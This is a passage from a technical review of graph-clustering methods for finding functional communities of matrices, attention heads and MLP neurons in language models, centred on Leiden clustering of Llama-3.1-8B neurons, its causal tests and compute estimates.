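Running the language model takes most of the computation. If the questions average 100 tokens, computing the gradients for 100 questions and testing accuracy before and after pruning takes about seven seconds per dataset on the accelerator assumed earlier. All 174 datasets then take about 20 minutes per model, not counting the time to load and save models. Other pruning levels need new accuracy tests but can reuse the gradients. Fine-tuning, which Bhandari and colleagues used to test the communities, is more demanding. Training all the weights of such a model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 108 GB. Bhandari and colleagues spread the work over several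 GPUs and moved part of the data to ordinary memory.

Bhandari and colleagues chose matrices as nodes because they considered handling individual parameters too computationally demanding. Using the model's 352,256 MLP neurons as nodes would be a feasible intermediate choice. LLM-Pruner already selects which neurons to keep, so no further pruning runs are necessary. The neuron graph would have 62 billion pairs, but it is the product of a table with only 53 rows and that table's transpose. A spectral solver could multiply by the two tables in turn, which takes about 75 million operations, 200 times fewer than one product on graph A. Graph B can't use this shortcut because it requires absolute values, but the neuron graph doesn't need them because none of its entries are negative. However, each neuron's record would be crude, showing only whether the neuron survived each pruning run.

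### Communities and skill categories

Bhandari and colleagues also ran Louvain on the skill network and compared its communities with the four categories from cognitive science. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models, both pruning strategies and every pruning level. Chance-corrected mutual information stayed between −0.05 and 0.10. The communities therefore matched these categories no better than a random grouping would.

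The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills, with all p-values below 0.05. But Louvain had grouped the matrices by their ties to skills, so some difference was inevitable.

The near-zero match is hard to interpret because a graph with no information about skills would also produce it. Suppose the pruner kept the same share $r_k$ of matrix k for every dataset. The edge between matrices k and l would then have a weight proportional to $r_kr_l$, which is the weight expected under modularity's null model given their degrees. If each node's edge to itself is included, every partition would have a modularity of zero. Any real communities must therefore come from differences between datasets, and summing over 174 datasets averages out many of them. The random sparsification also adds noise, which can lead Louvain to find spurious communities.

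Some structure may also come from the pruning rule. When the pruner removes whole heads and neurons, the four attention matrices of a layer all lose the same share of their weights, and so do the three MLP matrices. The 224 nodes then have at most 64 different profiles, and Louvain will tend to group matrices from the same layer for reasons unrelated to skills.

Bhandari and colleagues checked that pruning with real data gives different patterns from random pruning. This supports the pruning step but doesn't test the communities. A control that needs little computation would be to shuffle the 174 pruning results among the datasets and repeat the clustering. If the communities looked much the same, they would depend little on the skills.

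### Fine-tuning one community

For the fine-tuning test, Bhandari and colleagues matched each community with datasets that had a similar mix of skills, then trained only the matrices in that community. For comparison, they trained a random set of the same size, all the matrices, or none.

Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy for all three models. Training the matching community was not significantly better than training the random set, although it changed the weights more. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should use "distributed learning dynamics rather than rigid modular interventions". They compare language models with the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialized regions depend heavily on one another.

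The result is a good reason not to use these communities to choose which matrices to train, but it is weaker evidence against specialization. The random sets were close substitutes for the communities, because they replaced each matrix with one of the same type from one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may do similar work. The validation sets had 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, and a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed. Training all the matrices also adjusts far more weights, which alone could explain its lead.

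### What a matrix hides

A graph of matrices can show broad patterns, such as whether one group of tasks depends more on attention in the middle layers. But it can't separate two functions that share a matrix, and it barely changes when a function depends on a few neurons spread across many layers. Suppose 60 neurons, about two in each layer, survive pruning on one dataset but not on another. Each MLP matrix has 11,008 neurons, so the share that survives changes by about 0.02 percentage points. Even if all 60 were in one layer, the change would be about 0.5 percentage points.

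The choice of datasets also shapes the edges. If GPT-3.5 labels the same questions with both working memory and reasoning, the two skills will have similar ties to every matrix, however the model processes those questions. Some of the listed skills, such as echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound), have little to do with written questions. The accuracy factor also distorts the edges. If a model's accuracy on a dataset was already at chance, pruning can hardly lower it, so that dataset gets nearly full weight even though the model never had the skills the dataset was meant to test.

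### Comparing tasks by their neurons

Evidence from individual neurons suggests much more specialization. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They kept the neurons separate and clustered the tasks, which leaves only 1,035 pairs to compare. Clustering the largest model's 2.5 million MLP neurons would involve 3.2 trillion pairs.

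Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", while "The key on the table" requires "is". Han and colleagues scored each neuron by the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

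Han and colleagues measured the overlap of two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random lists of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. When the tasks were clustered into four groups by overlap, the groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Clustering by the similarity of the prompts' text scored at most 0.39. The separation was much weaker in GPT-2, which could solve only the language tasks, and most of it came from those tasks.

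Ablation supports the overlap results. Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values on the alternative prompt and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. Formal reasoning accounts for two thirds of the same-domain pairs, and many of its tasks are close variants, such as addition in digits and addition in words. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average within-domain drop to about 19 points. For social reasoning, the drop was 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 in other domains, a difference that was not statistically significant. This kind of ablation also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead used average activations in one of the models, the drops within domains shrank to between 1.8 and 8.0 points but were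 still at least about twice those across domains.

The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but they are mostly different neurons for each domain. A graph with one node per matrix would merge these neurons. The contrast between domains also shrinks as more neurons are included. Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. This could explain why Bhandari and colleagues found so little specialization, although the models, tasks and methods differ too.

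However, Han and colleagues did not partition the neurons, because a neuron can be on several lists and, in the largest model, at least 95% of neurons are on none. The four groups also depend on the tasks people selected to represent four domains.

Here too, clustering is the smallest part of the computation. The study uses about 49,000 prompt pairs. At 50 tokens per prompt, scoring the neurons of the 123-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on the assumed accelerator, and testing every combination of tasks by ablation would take about three days.

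### Heads and experts as nodes

Attention heads are a finer unit than matrices but still give small graphs. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, built a graph from weights alone, which avoids any choice of datasets. The strength of the tie between a component that writes to the residual stream through matrix W and one that reads from it through matrix R is

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

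where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of their virtual weight after scaling both weight vectors to length 1. Making a neuron's weights larger therefore doesn't strengthen its ties.

Wang computed these ties for both heads and neurons. For Pythia-6.9B, computing the 130 billion pairs took 11 minutes on one consumer GPU. Nearly all of these pairs join two neurons, which supports the earlier estimate that the edges of a graph as large as graph B take little time to compute. But the communities Wang reports are groups of heads. Ablating one community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. Much of this damage was predictable, because the community contained all five known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

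A graph of heads can also be built from activity. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, connected heads that respond similarly to the same questions and ran Louvain on the graph. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, they compared the quarter of heads that most influence the model's error with the rest. Of the influential heads, 89.3% had their connections concentrated in few communities, compared with 36.9% of the others. The influential heads were also more likely to have a large share of their connections inside their own community (49.4% against 23.8%). The cut-off for a large share was the median, so about half of all heads should have exceeded it, but these percentages imply that only 30% did. Many identical scores could explain the gap.

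Huang and colleagues then used both measures to decide how heavily to prune each head and layer. Across six models, this gave up to 20% lower perplexity than other ways of distributing the pruning. A head's position among the communities therefore helps predict how much it matters, but the result doesn't show that any community has its own function.

Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into coarse units, the experts. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so a graph of them would have at most 19 million edges. *BuddyMoE* (2025) recorded how often pairs of experts in a layer run on the same tokens and found that a few pairs run together far more often than others. It uses these pairs to choose a substitute when an expert is not in memory, but does not divide the experts into communities. Running together is also uncertain evidence of similarity, since the model may select two experts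 for the same token because they do different things.

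## Leiden on the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B

Graphs of heads, experts or matrices are small because each node stands for thousands or millions of weights. Shilov and colleagues, in a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, instead made each MLP neuron a node. Their graph covers the 430,080 neurons in layers 0 to 29 of Llama-3.1-8B, almost the whole network, and they partitioned it all at once. They then tested the communities on prompts they had not used to build the graph.

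### From prompts to edges

The pipeline scores each neuron at the last token of each prompt, using the activation-times-gradient formula given earlier. The score estimates how much switching the neuron off would change the model's top prediction. Scoring every neuron takes one backward pass per prompt, whereas ablating them one at a time would take 430,080 forward passes.

Shilov and colleagues checked the score against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had already found to carry out addition in the same model. On 256 addition prompts, the 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average scores included 17 of the 28. A random choice of 40 would include at least one of the 28 less than a tenth of the time. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons.

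The top five neurons in each of the 30 layers give 150 per prompt. These form 11,175 pairs, so ten million prompts add about 112 billion to the pair counts. The graph has 92 billion possible pairs, and most of them meet rarely or never. (These totals, like the other estimates below, are calculations from the published settings.)

Every prompt lists five neurons from every layer, so similar depth does not by itself link two neurons. This avoids the depth bands that graph A tends to produce. However, each neuron listed leaves fewer places for others in its layer. If each addition prompt listed five of the 28 addition neurons at random, any two of them would appear together on 2.6% of those prompts. Two neurons from groups of 28 in different layers would appear together on 3.2%.

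The z-scores have a simple form when two neurons appear on equally many lists:

$$z\approx\sqrt N\,(s-p)$$

Here N is the number of prompts, p is the share of all prompts on which each neuron appears, and s is the share of one neuron's prompts on which the other also appears. An edge stays if the two neurons share at least five prompts and z is at least 8. With ten million prompts, √N is about 3,162, so z reaches 8 when s exceeds p by only 0.25 percentage points.

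These filters are weaker for rare neurons than a z-score of 8 suggests. An average neuron appears on about 3,500 lists, and two such neurons need 11 shared prompts to pass. About one in 14 million unrelated pairs would pass by chance. But two neurons that appear on 1,800 lists each need only five shared prompts, and one in 44,000 unrelated pairs would reach that by chance. If a tenth of all pairs were like this, the graph would have about 200,000 accidental edges. These edges probably have little effect on the communities, because a community needs many strong ties among the same neurons, but a higher minimum count would remove them without running the model again.

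### Leiden at six resolutions

Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden with CPM. If the z-scores enter the CPM formula unchanged, the average z-score inside a community must exceed γ, counting missing edges as zero. By the formula above, two equally common neurons in a community must then share, on average, about eight percentage points more of their prompts than expected by chance when γ = 256. The main experiments used six values of γ, from 32 (one percentage point) to 1,024 (32 percentage points).

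The effect of a given γ therefore depends on the amount of data. With one million prompts, √N is only 1,000, so γ = 256 would require 26 points instead of eight. An analyst with fewer prompts would need a lower γ to get comparable groups.

The pipeline removes 17 neurons that Shilov and colleagues call "always on". The name suggests that they matter on almost any prompt, like the shared neurons that Pei and colleagues found in Llama 2. The pipeline also drops single neurons and communities of more than 128 neurons across all layers. Low values of γ tend to produce large communities, so the size limit probably explains why they contribute so little.

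### Three causal tests

A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers. Each test switches off some of the MLP neurons in those layers at the last token and measures the KL divergence between the original and changed next-token predictions. The KL divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Test | Neurons switched off in the tested layers | Required KL divergence |
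|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the original model gives one token a probability close to 1, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability falls to about 50%, and 0.2 means it falls to 82%. The layer test rules out cases in which the always-on neurons alone would have preserved the prediction.

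A community is "sufficient" here if it can replace the rest of the MLP neurons in the tested layers. It can't produce the prediction alone. The attention heads, the MLP neurons in all other layers and everything at earlier tokens stay active during the test.

### How many prompts the communities explain

Of 8.86 million held-out prompts, 10.3% had a community that passed the tests in at least one layer. A single community passed in at least four layers together for 8.7% of prompts, and in at least twelve for 3.3%. Small communities account for much of these results. When communities were limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, they still passed in at least one layer for 6.7% of prompts and in at least eight layers for 2.5%.

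The best single resolution, γ = 256, covers 5.7% of prompts, the best pair, 128 and 512, covers 8.1%, and the six chosen values together cover 10.28%. Using all 14 values that Shilov and colleagues tried, from 0.25 to 2,048, would raise this only to 10.37%. They first chose the six using the held-out prompts, which could have inflated the result, but a search that used only the training prompts picked the same six. Coverage was also nearly the same on the training prompts (10.21%), so the communities do not seem to be overfitted to the prompts that produced them.

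About 5% of the prompts came from sets chosen to include particular behaviours, such as grammar in four other languages, source code and quiz questions. These prompts probably do not inflate the result much, because a smaller experiment evaluated only on educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text reached 9.94%.

At γ = 256, just ten communities account for about 1.5% of all prompts. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the 5,281 communities at this resolution that each explained at least ten held-out prompts. Communities that complete common phrases, such as "make up", were the largest class, with 42.3% of the communities and 31.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained. Another 19.5% of communities mostly suppress a word that the model would otherwise predict too often. Grammar communities were only 2.9% of the total but explained 15.3% of the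 prompts. The labels are rough, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some may be wrong or too broad.

The classes also differ in depth. Communities that suppress a word are concentrated in the last layers, while retrieval and calculation communities peak around layers 17 to 22. Communities that finish a split word are most common in layer 0, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17.

### What the controls rule out

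Shilov and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring neurons on graphs built from one million prompts. They also shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. This preserves each community's size and layers, and the number of communities each neuron belongs to. The table gives the share of 852,263 prompts explained by up to 10,000 communities.

| How the neurons were ranked | Prompts explained |
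|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction (the main method) | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Main method, communities shuffled | 2.91% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
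| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |

The backward pass clearly justifies the extra computation. Scores based only on activations avoid it, but their communities explain fewer prompts than shuffled communities do. This is partly expected, because the gradient estimates the effect that the causal tests measure. The result also doesn't show whether co-activation graphs are useful in general. This experiment listed the neurons with the largest activations in each layer, whereas Hod and colleagues used correlations, which can link two neurons that are never among the most strongly activated.

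The shuffled communities explain almost 3% of prompts even though their members have no particular connection. One likely reason is that some single neurons are strong enough to pass the tests in their own layer, whatever community they are in. The one-layer figure of 10.3% therefore partly reflects strong neurons rather than groups. The 8.7% of prompts for which one community passes in four or more layers is better evidence that the grouping matters, and running the same shuffled control at four layers would strengthen it.

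### Six neurons for "an"

One of the communities at γ = 256 handles the agreement between the English article "an" and a following vowel. Its six neurons are each in a different layer, so partitioning each layer separately could not have found it.

Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which this community passed the tests, switched off all other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, and tried all 64 subsets of its six neurons. The average KL divergence was 4.56 with none of the six active and 0.06 with all of them active. Activating only neuron 11888 in layer 14 produced most of this reduction, bringing the divergence to 0.68, and adding neuron 3846 in layer 5 lowered it to 0.07.

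Yet removing any one of the six neurons from the full group, even the strong one, barely changed the prediction, leaving the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing both the neurons just mentioned raised it to 0.65, and also removing neuron 14182 in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues use the term "redundant voting" for this pattern, in which the neurons can compensate for one another's removal to different degrees.

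The test that Hod and colleagues used on image classifiers, which removes a cluster one layer at a time, would have missed this community.

Other communities depend on one member. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies words from earlier in the text. Removing neuron 6134 in layer 23 makes the other six nearly useless and raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A community that chooses between "there is" and "there are" has nine neurons, each in a different layer, spread from layer 0 to layer 29. Such communities show that the partition doesn't simply divide the network by depth.

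### What the graph and the tests cost

The paper does not state the prompt length, the number of edges, the hardware or the running time. The estimates below assume 100 tokens per prompt and the same accelerator as before. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass takes about the same number, because the method needs gradients for the activations but not for the weights. Ten million prompts then take 4 × 8 billion × 100 × 10 million operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁹.

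| Step | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring neurons on ten million prompts | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations | 3.7 days |
| Counting pairs | 112 billion increments | 19 minutes at 10⁸ a second |
| Leiden at six resolutions | At most 22 billion edges per run | Under two hours at the rate of Staudt and Meyerhenke |
| Testing one six-layer community on each held-out prompt | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ to 8.9 × 10²⁰ operations | 2.7 to 103 days |

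The graph can have at most 22 billion edges, because the filter requires at least five shared prompts per edge and all pairs of neurons together have only 112 billion shared appearances. The real number is probably far lower, because frequent pairs share many more than five prompts. Even with 22 billion edges, clustering would take about 2% of the time needed to score the neurons, provided that the communities are strong enough for Leiden to run at its usual speed.

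Spectral clustering of graph A takes under 10¹³ operations for 500 matrix-vector products, about four million times fewer than building the co-attribution graph, because graph A needs no data. Most of the computation for the co-attribution graph goes into finding which ties matter, before clustering begins.

Memory limits the counting step more than arithmetic does. A table with a four-byte counter for each of the 92 billion possible pairs would fill 370 GB. The lists of top neurons take only 6 GB for all ten million prompts. An analyst who keeps these lists can change the filters, the resolution or the number of prompts without running the model again. Shuffling the lists within each layer would also give a control for the graph itself, but it would require another count and a few more Leiden runs.

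The tests can take more computation than all the earlier steps combined. Shilov and colleagues test a community on every consecutive run of its layers, with three interventions per run. A community in S layers has S(S + 1)/2 runs, so a community in six layers needs 63 predictions under intervention per prompt, and one in all 30 layers needs 1,395. If each prediction required a full pass over 100 tokens, testing one six-layer community on every held-out prompt would take 103 days on one accelerator.

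The interventions affect only the last token, so a program can process the rest of the prompt once, store the result and repeat the calculation for the last token alone. This reduces the time from 103 days to less than three. Communities tested in the same layers can also share one layer test, since its result is the same for all of them. Even with this sharing, testing ten candidate communities per prompt instead of one would take about 12 days.

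The scoring could also take less compute. In a model such as Llama, the activations at the last token do not affect earlier tokens, so the backward pass can ignore everything before the last token, which saves almost half of the computation. Treating every token of a text as the end of a prompt would save more. One forward pass would then serve 100 predictions, each with its own short backward pass, and ten million predictions would take about an hour instead of 3.7 days. But neighbouring predictions share most of their context, so they would provide less independent evidence and make the z-scores too high.

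Fewer prompts may also be enough. The experiment with one million prompts explained 9.94% of its test prompts, compared with 10.28% for the full graph. A tenth of the data seems to give most of the coverage, although the comparison is inexact because the two sets of test prompts differ.

### Neurons that belong to several groups

At each resolution, Leiden assigns every neuron to exactly one community. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this may separate neurons that work together, or put a neuron that serves several functions in only one community.

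Leiden can choose the wrong community for a neuron. Suppose γ is 256 and a neuron has an average z-score of 300 with the six members of one community and 290 with the eight members of another. Joining the smaller community would raise the CPM score by 6 × (300 − 256) = 264, and joining the larger one would raise it by 8 × (290 − 256) = 272. Leiden therefore puts the neuron in the larger community, although its ties to the smaller one are stronger on average.

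A single missing neuron can make a real community fail the necessity test. Suppose Leiden had put the strongest "an" neuron in a different group. The other five would still be sufficient, since the divergence stays below 0.07 without it. But removing those five would leave the strongest neuron active, and the divergence would average only 0.68, just under the threshold of 0.7. In the necessity test, the other neurons in those layers also remain active, which might lower the divergence further. The method would therefore count the group as unnecessary on many prompts. This may account for some of the unexplained prompts.

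Pooling the six resolutions allows some overlap, because a neuron can be grouped with different neurons at each resolution. This may partly explain why pooling raises coverage so much. But within a single resolution, separate communities still can't share a neuron, even if two functions depend on it.

A simple extension would keep the Leiden partition and then let each neuron join every other community with which its average z-score exceeds γ. The neuron in the example would then belong to both communities. This would take about one more pass over the edges, adding only minutes to the clustering. The extra tests would add more time than that, because there would be more communities to test and they would be larger. It is not known whether coverage would rise.

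Overlap between communities matters even if each neuron has a single clear meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a hypothetical example from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. A neuron that recognizes pointed objects might have one role when active alone and another when active with a neuron for socks. A description of the neuron alone would then miss part of what it does, and so would a partition that assigns it to only one community.

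### Neurons as a unit of study

The method can find only behaviours that depend on fairly few neurons, but other work supports the idea that many do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made from MLP neurons are as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. They traced circuits for chosen tasks, so they did not need to search through ten million prompts, but this approach cannot find a behaviour that nobody thought to test.

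*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that the most active neurons explain most of the model's computation and are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. The transcoder features that match no single neuron varied between training runs, which makes them a less stable basis for a graph. However, they represented many interpretable concepts that single neurons do not, and a neuron graph could show each of these concepts only as a group of neurons.

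Nick Cammarata, also of Goodfire, made a broader claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. thezvi quotes it in *I Can See Everything*: a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but thezvi objects that the two results aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times gives a new estimate of about 70% for GPT-2 XL, from a random sample of 500 neurons.

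The dispute is about what counts as one meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still mixed unrelated ones. The dispute does not affect the communities of Shilov and colleagues, because the causal tests measure a group's effect on the predictions, however people describe its neurons. Descriptions could still help an analyst understand why a group works. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of every neuron in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model.

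No independent group seems to have repeated the community search. The result depends less on one partition because each community must pass the causal tests on its own, but a second team could still find a different set of communities with similar coverage.

### The other 90% of prompts

For almost nine in ten prompts, the method found no community that explains even one layer. Shilov and colleagues stress that this result is not evidence that the model handles those prompts without small groups of neurons. Their results were sensitive to the choice of prompts and to γ, and the pipeline can miss a group at several points.

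The method can miss rare behaviours. Suppose two neurons each appear on 10,000 of the ten million lists, mostly for unrelated reasons, but also work together on one rare behaviour. They would share ten prompts by chance. They need to share 36 to get an edge, about 111 for a z-score of 32 and about 820 for a z-score of 256. If all their ties were like this, a behaviour that appears in 100 prompts would produce edges in the graph but no community, even at the lowest of the six resolutions. Two neurons that respond only to that behaviour would have a very high z-score after five shared prompts. The method therefore favours frequent behaviours and specialized neurons, which may partly explain the share of grammar and fixed phrases among its results.

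Omitting layers 30 and 31 excludes 28,672 neurons. The communities that suppress words are concentrated in the last layers studied, so the two missing layers may well contain more of them.

The restriction to the last token is probably more serious. *ADAG* (2026) used 100 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, to find the token position of the neuron in each layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to each prediction. In layer 0, that neuron was at an earlier token more than half of the time, so a graph built only from the last token misses it for most predictions. The problem is smaller in later layers. The restriction may also explain why communities that finish a split word are so common in layer 0, since neurons there have had little chance to combine information from other tokens.

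If every position were included, counting pairs would take longer than running the model. Keeping the top five neurons per layer at each of 100 tokens gives 15,000 entries per prompt and about 112 million pairs. Ten million prompts would then need 10¹⁵ increments, 10,000 times as many as now. At 10⁸ increments a second, the counting would take about four months, while the passes through the model would still take 3.7 days. Keeping only the five strongest entries in each layer, whatever their position, would hold the number of pairs at 11,175 per prompt, and the graph could connect neurons that are active at different positions.
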